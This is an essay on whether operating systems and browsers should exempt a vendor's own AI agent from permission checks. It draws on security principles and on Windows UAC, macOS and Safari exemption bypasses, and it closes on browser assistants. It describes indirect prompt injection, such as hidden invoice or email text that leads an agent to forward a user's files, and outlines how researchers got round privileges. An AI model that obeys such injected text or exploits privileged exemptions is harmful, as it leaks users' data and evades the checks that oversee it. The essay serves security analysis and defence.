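# Should a developer's own AI agent be treated as untrusted by its host system?

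## What a host system is and what it means to distrust an agent

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal in repeated steps, with a language model choosing each action and ordinary software carrying it out. It needs resources to act on, such as files, a calendar, a mailbox, or a browser with the user's accounts open. Its host system is the operating system, browser, office suite or cloud platform that it runs on and that supplies those resources. Microsoft, Google, Apple and other makers of host systems now also make agents for them. An agent from the same company as the host is a first-party agent, and an agent from any other company or person is a third-party agent. Host systems commonly require outside programs to get permission before they access a user's files or camera. Whether the host's own agent should need permission too is an open question for these companies, and a version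 of it already concerned designers of secure computers in 1972.

### One request, with a check and without

A user might ask an assistant built into an operating system to read the invoices in a folder and email the total to an accountant. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request is handled by agents modelled on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, and a built-in assistant can work in much the same way. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored notes about the user and the new request into one long text. The model processes that text and returns a structured line that names a tool and its arguments, here a tool that lists the files in a folder. The runtime runs the tool and appends the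 output to the text. The model then returns the next call, and after a few rounds it returns the one that sends the email.

Under permission mediation, the host stops each of those calls before it takes effect. It identifies which program sent the request, which resource the program wants to use and what it would do with it. The host then checks the request against a policy or asks the user before opening the file or passing on the message. It allows the folder because the user chose it, and the accountant's address because the user named it.

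An exemption is a rule that lets named software skip a check because of who made it. With an exemption in place, the host recognises the assistant as the vendor's own, then opens the folder and sends the mail without checking the assistant's permissions or asking the user. On an ordinary day, the only difference the user would notice is that the work gets done faster.

Suppose, though, that one invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the whole folder to another address, and the model complies. If the host mediates the agent's requests, it sees that no policy covers that address and either refuses or asks for approval. If the agent is exempt from mediation, the email goes out. Mediation only gives the host a chance to refuse, so a policy that let the assistant email anyone would also have let the message through.

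### What a check has to be

Two principles behind this arrangement come from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage a program can do when it fails and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Neither principle makes an exception based on who wrote the program. But they offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may still be acceptable.

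Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an app. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it. An agent's purpose changes with each sentence the user types. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers share code and track problems. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes, but the model's context already contains text from the issue, which a stranger may have written. Wiping the context before setting a new policy is safe, but it discards the work done so far.

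Whatever does the checking, nothing else checks it. Security people call the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold the trusted computing base. The processor's memory protection belongs to it, and so do the core of the operating system and the permission checker itself. The classic account of what such a checker must be like is that of Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that some of those people would be malicious. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that compares every reference by any program to any other program, data or device with a list of what that user or program may do. The component has to meet three criteria:

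- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Under Anderson's explanation of the second criterion, any programs that designers exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must also meet the other two criteria by being tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The panel had an example in GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. Even if GCOS III is counted as the checker, it was far too big to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including supporting software, and several teams had already broken into it.

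By this standard, trusting an agent adds a language model to the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is awkward because the same prompt can produce different outputs, and nobody can prove that a model will enforce a rule every time. They imagine a monitor that refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once, and one who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance.

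Failing Anderson's test isn't enough to rule out an exemption. Anderson made the same criticism of every commercial system of the day, and the core of a modern operating system runs to millions of lines that nobody has fully verified, yet people rely on these systems. But a vendor that grants an exemption takes responsibility for the agent's behaviour on any input, with no other safeguard if the agent misbehaves.

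### Three meanings of "trusted"

Some of the disagreement about first-party agents comes from the word "trusted". Calling a program trusted can mean that you know who made it, that nobody has altered it since, or that it will behave predictably even when an attacker chooses its input. A program can have the first two properties without the third.

A host usually recognises its vendor's software by a digital signature. The vendor computes a short fingerprint of the program file and signs it with a secret key. The host recomputes the fingerprint and uses the vendor's public key to check that the signature matches. A match establishes that the holder of the key released the file and that nobody has changed it since. The check does not cover what the program does when it meets hostile input.

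For conventional software that gap is often tolerable, because the signed code largely fixes the program's behaviour. A vendor can review the code before signing it and have some idea of what it is vouching for. An agent's behaviour also depends on the emails and documents it processes after the signing. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to software that fetches and executes new code while running. Web browsers deal with such code by confining scripts and by checking that a third party's script is the one the site's developer approved. That check can't be applied to a newly arrived email, because there is no approved version to compare it with.

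Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material an AI model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, separates direct injection, where the user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, where the text is in a web page, document or tool output. The white-on-white invoice is an indirect injection. The Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack: an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that make the user's email agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The weakness comes from how agents assemble their text. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context.

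Users often want an agent to act on instructions it finds in what it reads, so telling the model to ignore all of them would not work. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that sets out to summarise one GitLab issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and summarises both. This differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and a model does not reliably judge either.

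For this reason the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning. This is called containment. A separate account, a sandbox (an environment with restricted access) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer) limits what the agent can reach, regardless of the model's output. The Forum also cites the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that data theft becomes much more likely when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The invoice task has all three. Removing any one defeats the attack, but here it would also stop the assistant from doing the job, unless the limit is narrow, such as allowing email only to the accountant.

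### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a related failure at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The company had altered the compiler to record statistics in a file in that directory, and so gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

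The compiler was the system's own program and nobody had tampered with it, so a valid signature would not have prevented the problem. Hardy insists that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody else gave it the licence. The compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the company that installed it, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy named such a program a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them.

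Tymshare first tried a patch that let a program switch explicitly between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so a file name alone would not give anyone access.

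The assistant in the invoice example is such a deputy. It acts with the user's authority and, under an exemption, the vendor's too, while the author of the invoice has neither. In one respect it is worse off than the compiler, which had separate code for statistics and debugging, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model works from a single stream of text without that separation. Giving it a set of access tokens helps only if the host has already limited the set to the task, since an injected instruction can make the model pick the wrong token as easily as the wrong file name.

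### Zero trust, and what it leaves open

Companies learned a similar lesson about their networks. They used to put a firewall around the network and trust whatever was inside, so an attacker who got past it once could move about freely. The alternative is zero trust. Its standard statement is *Zero Trust Architecture*, by Rose, Borchert and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. The abstract rules out any implicit trust based solely on where an asset is or who owns it.

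Four of the seven tenets in NIST's Zero Trust Architecture apply to software an organisation owns. Requests from inside its own network must meet the same security requirements as requests from elsewhere. The organisation grants access one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs, and access to one resource does not carry over to another. It monitors the condition of everything it owns, because "no asset is inherently trusted". It also enforces authentication and authorisation before allowing access. NIST counts applications and other non-human entities among the "subjects" that make requests, so these rules cover a company's own agent.

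NIST's tenets allow an organisation to place more confidence in a request from a device it owns than in the same request from a stranger's device, because its own device may carry credentials that justify this. NIST says policy should balance security against availability, usability and cost, and it calls the tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The tenets apply to work within an organisation or with its partners, not to consumer-facing services.

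"Owned" here means owned by whoever runs the network. A bank that buys Windows laptops owns the laptops, but Microsoft made the assistant on them. Zero trust applies fairly directly to the bank's administrator, who has to decide what that assistant may reach, less directly to Microsoft, and hardly at all to someone with a laptop at home. Extending it to a vendor's treatment of its own agent is an argument by analogy, which NIST did not make in 2020. The analogy is good because zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside, and an injected instruction puts one there.

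NIST is now working on agents, beginning with identity. A system can check every request only if it knows which program sent it, as Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted in describing complete mediation. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked industry how zero-trust principles could apply to agents, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The project starts with agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control and visibility, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. So NIST wants to identify and restrict an organisation's own agents first. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

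NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. An agent that runs under the user's account can impersonate the user and access whatever the user can, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. Windows 11 now offers agents separate accounts. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. NIST is still collecting comments and has not yet published its planned practice guide. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists least privilege and traceable identity first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

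### The same checks, different permissions

Uniform mediation means sending every agent's requests through the same checks, whoever made the agent. It doesn't require a host to give every agent the same access. An operating system could let its own assistant read the documents folder by default and make a third-party agent ask first, and still mediate uniformly, provided both requests reach the same checker and leave the same kind of record. Exempting the assistant from the checks may produce the same results as a generous policy for months, but the difference matters when somebody wants to narrow the assistant's access or find out what it did. Under a generous policy, the assistant's permission is an entry that an administrator can inspect and revoke, whereas an exempt agent has no such entry.

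How much access the policy should grant is a separate question. *AI Agents Security*, a developer's post from September 2025, recommends treating an agent as an untrusted outsider "even if it is something that you built", and giving it exactly the access of the user it represents. The post compares this to a prison that admits a defence lawyer without assuming the lawyer is on its side. A commenter objected that an agent can do damage that the user could do but never would, such as buying gift cards and sending them to a thief. The developer replied that this harms one customer and leaves the system intact, just as a bank has a smaller problem when a customer is swindled than when a teller is. But some users, like tellers, have access to other people's records. An agent working for someone in the personnel department inherits access to everyone's file, so the user's permissions can only be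 an upper limit, and the task needs far less.

### The case for exemption

One serious reason for a company to exempt its own agent from checks is that the company already controls the system. It wrote the core of the operating system, the permission checker and the updater that can replace both overnight, so its own permission dialogs could not stop it from taking a user's invoices. Anderson acknowledged in 1972 that nobody can guarantee that software maintained by its manufacturer contains no hidden entrance. Anyone who installs the system has therefore trusted the vendor with everything on it. On this argument, a check on the vendor's assistant doesn't help the user, because the vendor can remove it, and the engineers who build it could be working on something that does.

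The vendor also usually knows more about its own agent than about a third-party one. It has its agent's source code and test results, and often the model and its training history. It can attack the agent for months before release, train the model to resist injected instructions, choose every tool the agent ships with and fix a fault within hours. For a third-party agent, it may have little more than a file and the developer's assurances. Permission checks compensate for not knowing enough about software, so it makes sense to apply fewer of them to software the vendor knows better. Accepted practice tends to support this. NIST allows more confidence in known devices, and the Frontier Model Forum describes developers who steer users towards directories of vetted tools and reserve sandbox trials for the rest.

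Checks also take time and attention. An agent may make dozens of calls in one task, and a user who has to approve each one might save little effort by delegating. Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge a basic conflict between asking for consent and letting an agent act. Saltzer and Schroeder held that protection works only if people can apply it routinely and correctly, and people who see a stream of prompts learn to click "allow" without reading. If the vendor's agent rarely misbehaves, exempting it from checks saves the user's attention for software that misbehaves more often, which could make the whole system safer.

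Finally, some functions need deep access. An assistant that can read whatever is on the screen, in any application, and operate it with clicks and keystrokes works below the level at which apps request access to a folder or a contact list. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write policies for single clicks, since the same click may open a menu or transfer money. Some code must also run beneath the permission checks, because the code that performs them cannot be subject to them. The vendor already writes and maintains this privileged layer, so it is the obvious party to build any useful function that has to run there. Giving every other agent maker the same access would multiply the programs that can do serious harm.

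## Windows 7 and macOS: the vendor's own programs excused from security checks

Vendors acted on these arguments long before they had AI agents. In 2009 Microsoft let the programs that came with Windows skip a prompt that every other program had to go through. In 2020 Apple let some of its programs bypass the firewalls that Mac users had installed, and its browser, Safari, could use the camera without the consent that macOS required for other browsers. The exempt programs mostly did what their makers intended, but other software exploited their privileges, and that caused the problems.

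### Windows 7: fewer prompts for Microsoft's programs

Windows gives most people an administrator account when they set up a PC. Before Windows Vista, that meant any program they started could change anything on the machine. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which starts programs with only some of the account's rights. A program that needs the rest, to install software for instance, has to request them, and Windows shows a prompt asking the user to agree. Gaining these extra rights is called elevation.

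Vista's users complained loudly about the number of prompts, and Microsoft had reason to fear that they would turn UAC off and lose its protection altogether. This was a serious case for showing fewer prompts. Windows 7 introduced automatic elevation, which by default let programs that came with Windows gain administrator rights without a prompt, while other programs still needed one. The option's label on the settings screen was "Don't notify me when I make changes to Windows settings".

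The fullest account of the mechanism came from a Windows developer outside the company, Leo Davidson, who insisted that he was no security researcher. Davidson's *Windows 7 UAC whitelist* (2009) identifies three groups of software with special treatment:

- About 70 programs elevated themselves. Whoever or whatever started one of them, the whole program ran with administrator rights and no prompt appeared.
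- A larger set of programs could create elevated components without a prompt. A component here is a piece of Windows that does a job for other programs. A program in this group kept its ordinary rights, but it could have a component with administrator rights copy a file into a protected folder.
- The third group was the components themselves, including the one that handles file operations.

Windows recognised the programs by Microsoft's signature and by declarations inside the files, not by literal lists. The second group seemed to include every signed program that shipped with Windows, among them Calculator, Notepad and Paint, which never used the privilege. Davidson opened Paint, used its file-opening window to create a folder in a protected part of the disk, and saw no prompt. He doubted that anyone at Microsoft had intended this.

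### Whose code was running

Davidson then wrote a program with ordinary rights and no Microsoft signature. It placed some of its code inside a Microsoft program that was already running, usually Explorer, which is always there because it draws the desktop. From inside Explorer, that code could create the elevated components. On 5 February 2009 he had a version that copied a file into a protected folder without the user's consent. Four days later he had one that could run any command with administrator rights. The work took about a day and a half, and he used only documented functions that Windows provides for purposes such as debugging.

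Windows checked which process, or running program, the request came from, but not where the code making the request had come from. Explorer passed this check. Microsoft's signature applied to the Explorer file on the disk, but by the time the request arrived, the running copy also contained code that Microsoft had never seen.

Putting code into another program was an old technique, but it had usually gained an attacker nothing, because a program like Explorer had the same rights as the attacker's own. The exemption gave Explorer a privilege that the attacker's program lacked, which made Explorer a useful target. This weakens the argument that a vendor can exempt software because it has vetted it. Microsoft could have found no fault in Explorer's code, because the weakness was that Windows let other programs put code into Explorer.

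The exemption is also a problem for the argument from control. Nobody proposed UAC as a defence against Microsoft, but exempting Microsoft's programs gave some of the company's power over the PC to anyone who could take over one of them.

Two other researchers, Rafael Rivera and Long Zheng, found simpler routes. One of the self-elevating programs was RunDll32, a confused deputy. Its purpose is to run code from other files, so it ran anybody's code with administrator rights. The control panel for UAC itself also accepted simulated keystrokes, so a short script could turn the prompts off. Microsoft at first defended the behaviour as intended, then changed both programs after much criticism, but did not address Davidson's method.

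### "Not a security boundary"

Microsoft considered UAC a security feature, not a security boundary. The company commits to defending a security boundary, so it treats any way across one as a vulnerability and fixes it. Ways around UAC had no such priority. On its blog about the making of Windows 7, Microsoft argued that once hostile code is running on a machine, nothing it does afterwards matters. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, added in July 2009 that the new default was "no more or less secure" against malware than Vista's. He also said that Microsoft did not extend automatic elevation to other companies' programs because their developers would then stop fixing programs that required administrator rights unnecessarily.

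This argument has some merit, because malware on Vista could tamper with the user's settings, wait for the user to approve a legitimate request and use that approval to elevate itself. Davidson conceded this but thought the delay mattered. Malware that has to wait may do so for days, during which an antivirus update could catch it, whereas malware that can elevate at once has time to hide from the antivirus.

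He also thought Microsoft should either close the gap that let programs elevate without the user's knowledge or, if such elevation didn't matter, stop showing the prompts for anyone's software. Under the Windows 7 default, honest programs from other companies still had to interrupt their users with prompts that dishonest ones could avoid. Russinovich's point about lazy developers doesn't really answer this, because Windows could have required every program to request elevation properly and then granted the request without a prompt, as it did for Explorer.

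Davidson also complained that the arrangement was unfair. Users could not add another company's program to the exempt group or remove one of Microsoft's. A Microsoft support reply cited "security considerations" as the reason for keeping others out, although the list was itself the security hole. Davidson used a different file manager, so Explorer's exemption exposed him to risk without giving him any convenience. Even Process Explorer, a Microsoft tool that did not come with Windows, needed the user's approval where the bundled Task Manager did not. He called the arrangement anti-competitive, and European regulators have since taken up the same kind of complaint over Android. He wrote that the core of Windows should treat Microsoft's programs with "the same level of distrust as any other unelevated process".

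Davidson also made a constructive suggestion, which bears on the argument that checks demand too much attention. He thought UAC was well designed but that Microsoft's own applications used it badly. In 2007 he had filmed Explorer next to Directory Opus, a rival file manager that did the same jobs under the same rules with fewer prompts. Opus could keep a permission until a job finished. It also had an optional mode in which the user approved once and then worked without further prompts for a limited time, though Davidson admitted that other programs could exploit this mode while it was on. Microsoft could have rewritten Explorer along these lines. The exemption let Microsoft avoid that work, but it didn't help people on non-administrator accounts, who saw as many prompts as before and had to type a password at each one.

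### Eighty-one ways round

Microsoft's antivirus software began detecting Davidson's demonstration programs, but apparently only those exact copies, since recompiled versions got past it. In 2020 he noted that the original programs still worked on Windows 10.

UACMe, a public collection of techniques for bypassing UAC, listed 81 of them when James Forshaw wrote about UAC in January 2026 for Google Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Microsoft had fixed some over the years without announcing it, and others still worked on the latest Windows 11. The list covers UAC as a whole, so not every technique depends on automatic elevation. But Forshaw reports that malware regularly uses known bypasses, and that silent elevation was harder on Vista because most methods still led to a prompt. That counts against Russinovich's claim that the two defaults were equivalent.

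Microsoft has since accepted much of this. Its *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) introduced Administrator Protection, a replacement for UAC in Windows 11 that removes automatic elevation because malware can exploit it. Under UAC, an administrator's limited and elevated programs shared one account, with the same files and settings, so a limited program could tamper with something an elevated one would read later. Administrator Protection gives elevated programs a separate hidden account. When the user approves a request, ideally with a face, fingerprint or PIN, Windows creates credentials for that account, gives them to the requesting program, and destroys them when the program closes.

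Chester's *Administrator Protection Review* (2025), an outside review of a test version, found one kind of automatic elevation still in place, for certain commands that run when someone signs in. Only an administrator can add to them. The review also describes how Windows guards the hidden account, which has no password. Only the program that shows the prompt may obtain credentials for it. This is also an exemption, but it covers a single program that needs it to do its job. That is far closer to the requirements for a reference monitor than the Windows 7 list, which included Paint.

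Chester quotes Microsoft's warning that users would see more prompts than before, but "many fewer than the Vista days" because the company had cleaned up the places where its own software triggered them. Davidson had recommended roughly this in 2009.

### Nine bypasses of the replacement

Microsoft asked Forshaw to help test Administrator Protection before its release, presumably because he had found so many ways around UAC. He found nine ways to gain administrator rights without a prompt, and Microsoft has fixed them all. Some were old, publicly documented UAC techniques that Microsoft had been under no pressure to fix while UAC was not a security boundary. The new feature reused UAC's code, so it inherited what Forshaw calls "almost 20 years of unfixed bypasses".

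The attack he found most interesting combined five separate Windows behaviours, and he had trouble pointing to any of them as the bug. He had known about the central oddity for years, but found no practical use for it until Administrator Protection changed the point at which Windows creates certain records for an elevated program. He doesn't blame Microsoft's testers for missing the attack. A vendor's vetting covers the combinations that somebody thought to try, and even he didn't see the danger until he had the new feature to examine.

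Five of the nine bypasses stemmed from another exemption, which Forshaw described in a second post for Google Project Zero in February 2026. Screen readers and on-screen keyboards have to read and operate the windows of every program, including those with administrator rights, which Windows normally shields from programs with fewer rights. Since Vista, Windows has therefore offered accessibility software a special status, UI Access, that lifts much of this restriction. Windows shows no prompt when such a program starts, because some users could not answer the prompt without the program. Of all the exempted programs discussed here, these have the strongest case for needing deep access.

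Any developer's program, not just Microsoft's, could also have this status if it declared the need, carried a recognised signature and sat in a folder that only administrators can change. But the tests covered only the program's file, not everything the program would load once it was running. The on-screen keyboard loaded part of its code from a location that depended on the user's own settings, so Forshaw could substitute his own code by changing a setting. In the first version of Administrator Protection, accessibility programs still ran under the limited user's account but had enough power to take over an elevated program.

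Microsoft's fix let these accessibility programs keep their special status but moved them to a restricted form of the hidden account, where the user's settings no longer affect them. An AI assistant that reads the screen and clicks needs much the same access. Microsoft's fix suggests that a host can grant such access and still isolate it from the rest of the user's software, although Microsoft took nearly twenty years to do so.

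Forshaw thinks the new feature is an improvement if Microsoft turns it on by default. He would have preferred a bolder design that let users grant a specific right for a specific task. He expects malware to keep gaining administrator rights by getting users to accept the prompt, which no change to the mechanism behind the prompt can prevent.

### Is it on?

Microsoft has not turned on Administrator Protection by default. It released the feature in an optional update in October 2025 but had disabled it by 1 December. Forshaw describes the cause as an application compatibility problem, and Microsoft calls it a reliability issue. Some testers began to get the feature back in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7961 (Beta Channel)* (2026). GCVE's vulnerability database entry *MSRC_CVE-2026-42829* (2026) records another bypass, which Microsoft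 disclosed in June and rated "Important". STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) lists the bypass's severity as 7.8 out of 10, with an official fix available and no known exploitation.

The general rollout resumed on 27 August 2026. The release notes, Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), state that the feature is off by default and "not classified as a formal security boundary". Microsoft has retreated from its position of May 2025, when it said that the design made elevation a security boundary and that it aimed to enable the feature by default "very soon". The new wording leaves it unclear whether the company will go on treating every bypass as a vulnerability. The feature still prevents automatic elevation, and Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), the documentation of the same date, states that the user must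 authorise every administrative operation. But this applies only where someone has switched the feature on. Seventeen years after Davidson's demonstration, Microsoft's own programs can still elevate themselves on an ordinary Windows 11 PC with the default settings.

### macOS Big Sur: going round other people's firewalls

In Apple's case, the exempt programs skipped another company's check that the user had chosen. A firewall on a Mac can show which programs are connecting to the internet and block them. A virtual private network (VPN) routes traffic through an intermediary, which hides the user's address from the sites they visit. Makers of these tools used to install code in the core of macOS. With Big Sur, in 2020, Apple was retiring that method and required the tools to use a framework it provided. Traffic from certain Apple programs did not pass through that framework.

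Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who also develops a Mac firewall, said over 50 programs were exempt (*ContentFilterExclusionList Gone in macOS 11.2 Beta 2*, blog post, 2021), though other counts differ slightly. Apple's list of exempt programs, called ContentFilterExclusionList, included the App Store, Maps and iCloud, according to MacRumors' *macOS Big Sur 11.2 Beta 2 Removes Feature Letting Apple Apps Bypass* (2021). Firewalls could not inspect or filter what these programs sent, and VPN users risked exposing their real address and location to these programs.

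Apple told the news site ZDNet that the list was temporary and resulted from bugs that came up in retiring the old method. That is plausible, and more modest than a general claim that Apple's software deserves trust. A reader commenting on the MacRumors report made a better argument, that perhaps macOS should be able to fetch new malware definitions no matter what a firewall does. That would justify exempting one updater, but it's hard to see how it would justify exempting Maps. The same reader guessed that once the list existed, teams all over Apple signed up for it. The only direct evidence for this is the length of the list, though the presence of Paint and Calculator on Microsoft's list suggests that it is easy to get a program added.

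Wardle found that malware could send its own traffic through the exempt programs, and he called finding a way to do this trivial. macOS let the traffic through based on which program sent it, without checking who had caused the program to send it, so a user's firewall would not have shown it.

Researchers had found the list in October 2020, and Apple removed it in the second test version of macOS 11.2, in January 2021. Wardle attributed the removal to bad press and many bug reports. Jeffrey Paul, another critic quoted in the same post, wrote in February that users could now block the remaining traffic they objected to without affecting the device's overall operation. If so, the exemption had benefited Apple's customers very little. That may be why Apple removed it in three months, while automatic elevation is still the Windows default. Removing Microsoft's exemption would mean more prompts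 for millions of people, whereas few Mac users would have noticed the removal of Apple's.

### Safari: two layers of consent and only one in use

macOS has a consent system, Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC), that asks the user before an app can use the camera, the microphone, the contacts or certain folders. Apps can also carry entitlements, which are privileges recorded in their signatures, and Apple reserves some of these for its own software. Microsoft's *New macOS vulnerability, “HM Surf”, could lead to unauthorized data access* (2024) describes one such private entitlement, which lets an app skip the consent check for whatever resources it names. Safari had it for the address book, the camera and the microphone, among other things.

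Even with the exemption, Safari asked the user before letting each website use the camera, and it stored the answers. Microsoft's researchers thought that reasonable, since TCC grants access to whole apps and a browser has to distinguish between websites. However, Chrome, Firefox and Edge keep the same sort of list and still go through the macOS prompt the first time they need the camera, so asking about each site is no reason to skip that prompt. The exemption saved Safari's users only one click per resource.

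Apple had dealt with the problem that Microsoft left open in 2009. Safari loads only code libraries that carry the right developer's signature, so an attacker would struggle to run foreign code inside it. HM Surf got round this by changing Safari's data instead of its code. Safari kept its record of permitted sites in files under the user's home folder. macOS protected those files, but Microsoft's researchers found a way to remove the protection and edit them. Safari then treated the researchers' own web page as permitted and let it take a picture and read the device's location, without Safari or macOS prompting the user.

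Safari followed its rules correctly, but it could not verify that the user had made the choices in the file. Because of the entitlement, there was no second check to catch a false choice.

Other browsers had no such entitlement, so an attacker who edited Chrome's list of permitted sites would still trigger the macOS prompt for Chrome itself. But someone who has used Chrome for a video call has already given it camera access, and from then on only Chrome's own list stops a website from using the camera. The system's check still protects people who have never given the browser access, and it lets others revoke the access they gave. Microsoft acknowledged the wider problem and said it was working with other browser makers to protect their settings files.

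It is uncertain whether anyone has used HM Surf in a real attack. Microsoft's security software detected suspicious activity on one customer's Mac, which the researchers linked to Adload, a common family of Mac malware. The malware had added an address to the lists of sites approved to use the camera and microphone. But the file it changed belonged to Chrome, and the researchers had not seen the steps leading up to the change, so they could not determine whether the malware was exploiting HM Surf. The incident is therefore weak evidence that criminals have exploited Safari's exemption, though it is decent evidence that they tamper with browsers' permission lists.

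Apple released a fix on 16 September 2024. Microsoft describes new protections that stop outside programs from modifying Safari's settings files, and mentions no change to the entitlement. Apple seems to have kept the exemption and protected the files it depends on. That fixes this flaw, but it means the camera's privacy also depends on those files staying protected.

### Sploitlight and the data an AI feature leaves behind

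Spotlight, the search tool built into macOS, has to read people's files to index them. Asking for consent folder by folder would make it fairly useless, so its indexing service has privileged access. Spotlight also accepts plug-ins from other developers so that Outlook, for example, can make its emails searchable. These plug-ins run inside Apple's indexing process and have access to the same files.

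Apple knew this was risky and confined the plug-ins tightly. A plug-in could not read or write any file except the one that Spotlight was scanning at that moment. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft showed that a plug-in could still pass the file's contents out through the system's log, where another program could read them. The plug-in needed no signature, and the program that installed it needed no permission for the file's folder, because Apple's process did the reading. As with Explorer in 2009, code from elsewhere ran inside the vendor's privileged process. Apple fixed the flaw, which the researchers called Sploitlight, on 31 March 2025.

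Sploitlight was worse than earlier flaws of its kind because the files it exposed now included caches from Apple Intelligence, the AI features that Apple installs by default on newer Macs. These caches hold information inferred about the user. Microsoft's researchers could extract precise locations with times, the names attached to recognised faces, searches within the photo library and details of recently deleted pictures. Email summaries were also accessible. Some of this information syncs between devices on the same iCloud account, so an attacker on someone's Mac could also learn things about their iPhone.

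An assistant that accumulates knowledge about its user makes every other privileged program that can read that knowledge more valuable to an attacker. This happened here even though no AI system misbehaved or was tricked. Spotlight's exemption was far older than Apple Intelligence and became more dangerous without anyone changing it. A vendor that reviews an exemption only when granting it will miss this increase in risk.

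### Programs that don't obey what they read

In all these cases, the attacker first had to get software running on the victim's machine, so Microsoft could argue in 2009 that the machine was already compromised before automatic elevation played any part. That argument does not work for an agent. Paint would only display a picture of the words "copy this file into the system folder", but an assistant with Paint's old privilege might carry them out. The sender would then have used that privilege without installing anything, and the user would only have opened a message.

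Some of the repairs also would not work for an AI agent. Safari's rule about libraries relies on signatures, which would not stop a sentence in an email from misleading the agent. Windows can now give its privileged programs a separate account. Doing the same for an agent would limit what it could reach if misled, but it could still misuse the access its task requires.

Another limitation of the older cases is that they are known because something went wrong and a researcher published it. Windows and macOS contain other exemptions that have never caused any reported trouble, and without a count of those, nobody can work out how often exemptions fail. The cases also don't show how easily an outsider could borrow an agent's privileges, which requires evidence from agents themselves. Davidson needed a day and a half and a good knowledge of Windows to borrow Explorer's privileges. Borrowing an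 agent's could take much less skill, since it takes instructions in plain English, or the model could refuse nearly every attempt.

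## Gemini in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet: assistants with built-in browser privileges

Some of that evidence comes from browsers, several of which now have a built-in agent. Google put its Gemini assistant into a side panel in Chrome, and Perplexity, an AI search company, built a browser called Comet around its own assistant. In both, the same company makes the host and the agent, and the agent has powers that the browser denies to websites and to other developers' add-ons. Researchers have taken over those powers by inserting code into a page the browser trusted, much as Davidson did with Explorer, and by writing text that misled the model.

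### How a browser keeps websites, extensions and the computer apart

A browser constantly runs code written by strangers. A news page may run scripts from the newspaper and several advertisers while another tab is logged in to a bank. The same-origin policy stops those scripts from reading the bank's page. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an origin combines the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port number in a page's address. When a script requests data, the browser compares the origin of the page running the script with the origin of the data, and refuses unless all three parts match. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same page therefore have different origins. The policy covers only automated transfers, so a person can still copy a figure from the bank's page and paste it into an email.

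Extensions are add-ons that users install, such as ad blockers, and they have more power than websites. With the right permissions, an extension can rewrite the pages a user visits and alter the traffic between the browser and a site. But according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an extension cannot command another extension or control the browser itself. The browser also limits websites' access to the computer it runs on. A website has to ask before it uses the camera, and it can normally read only the files that the user picks.

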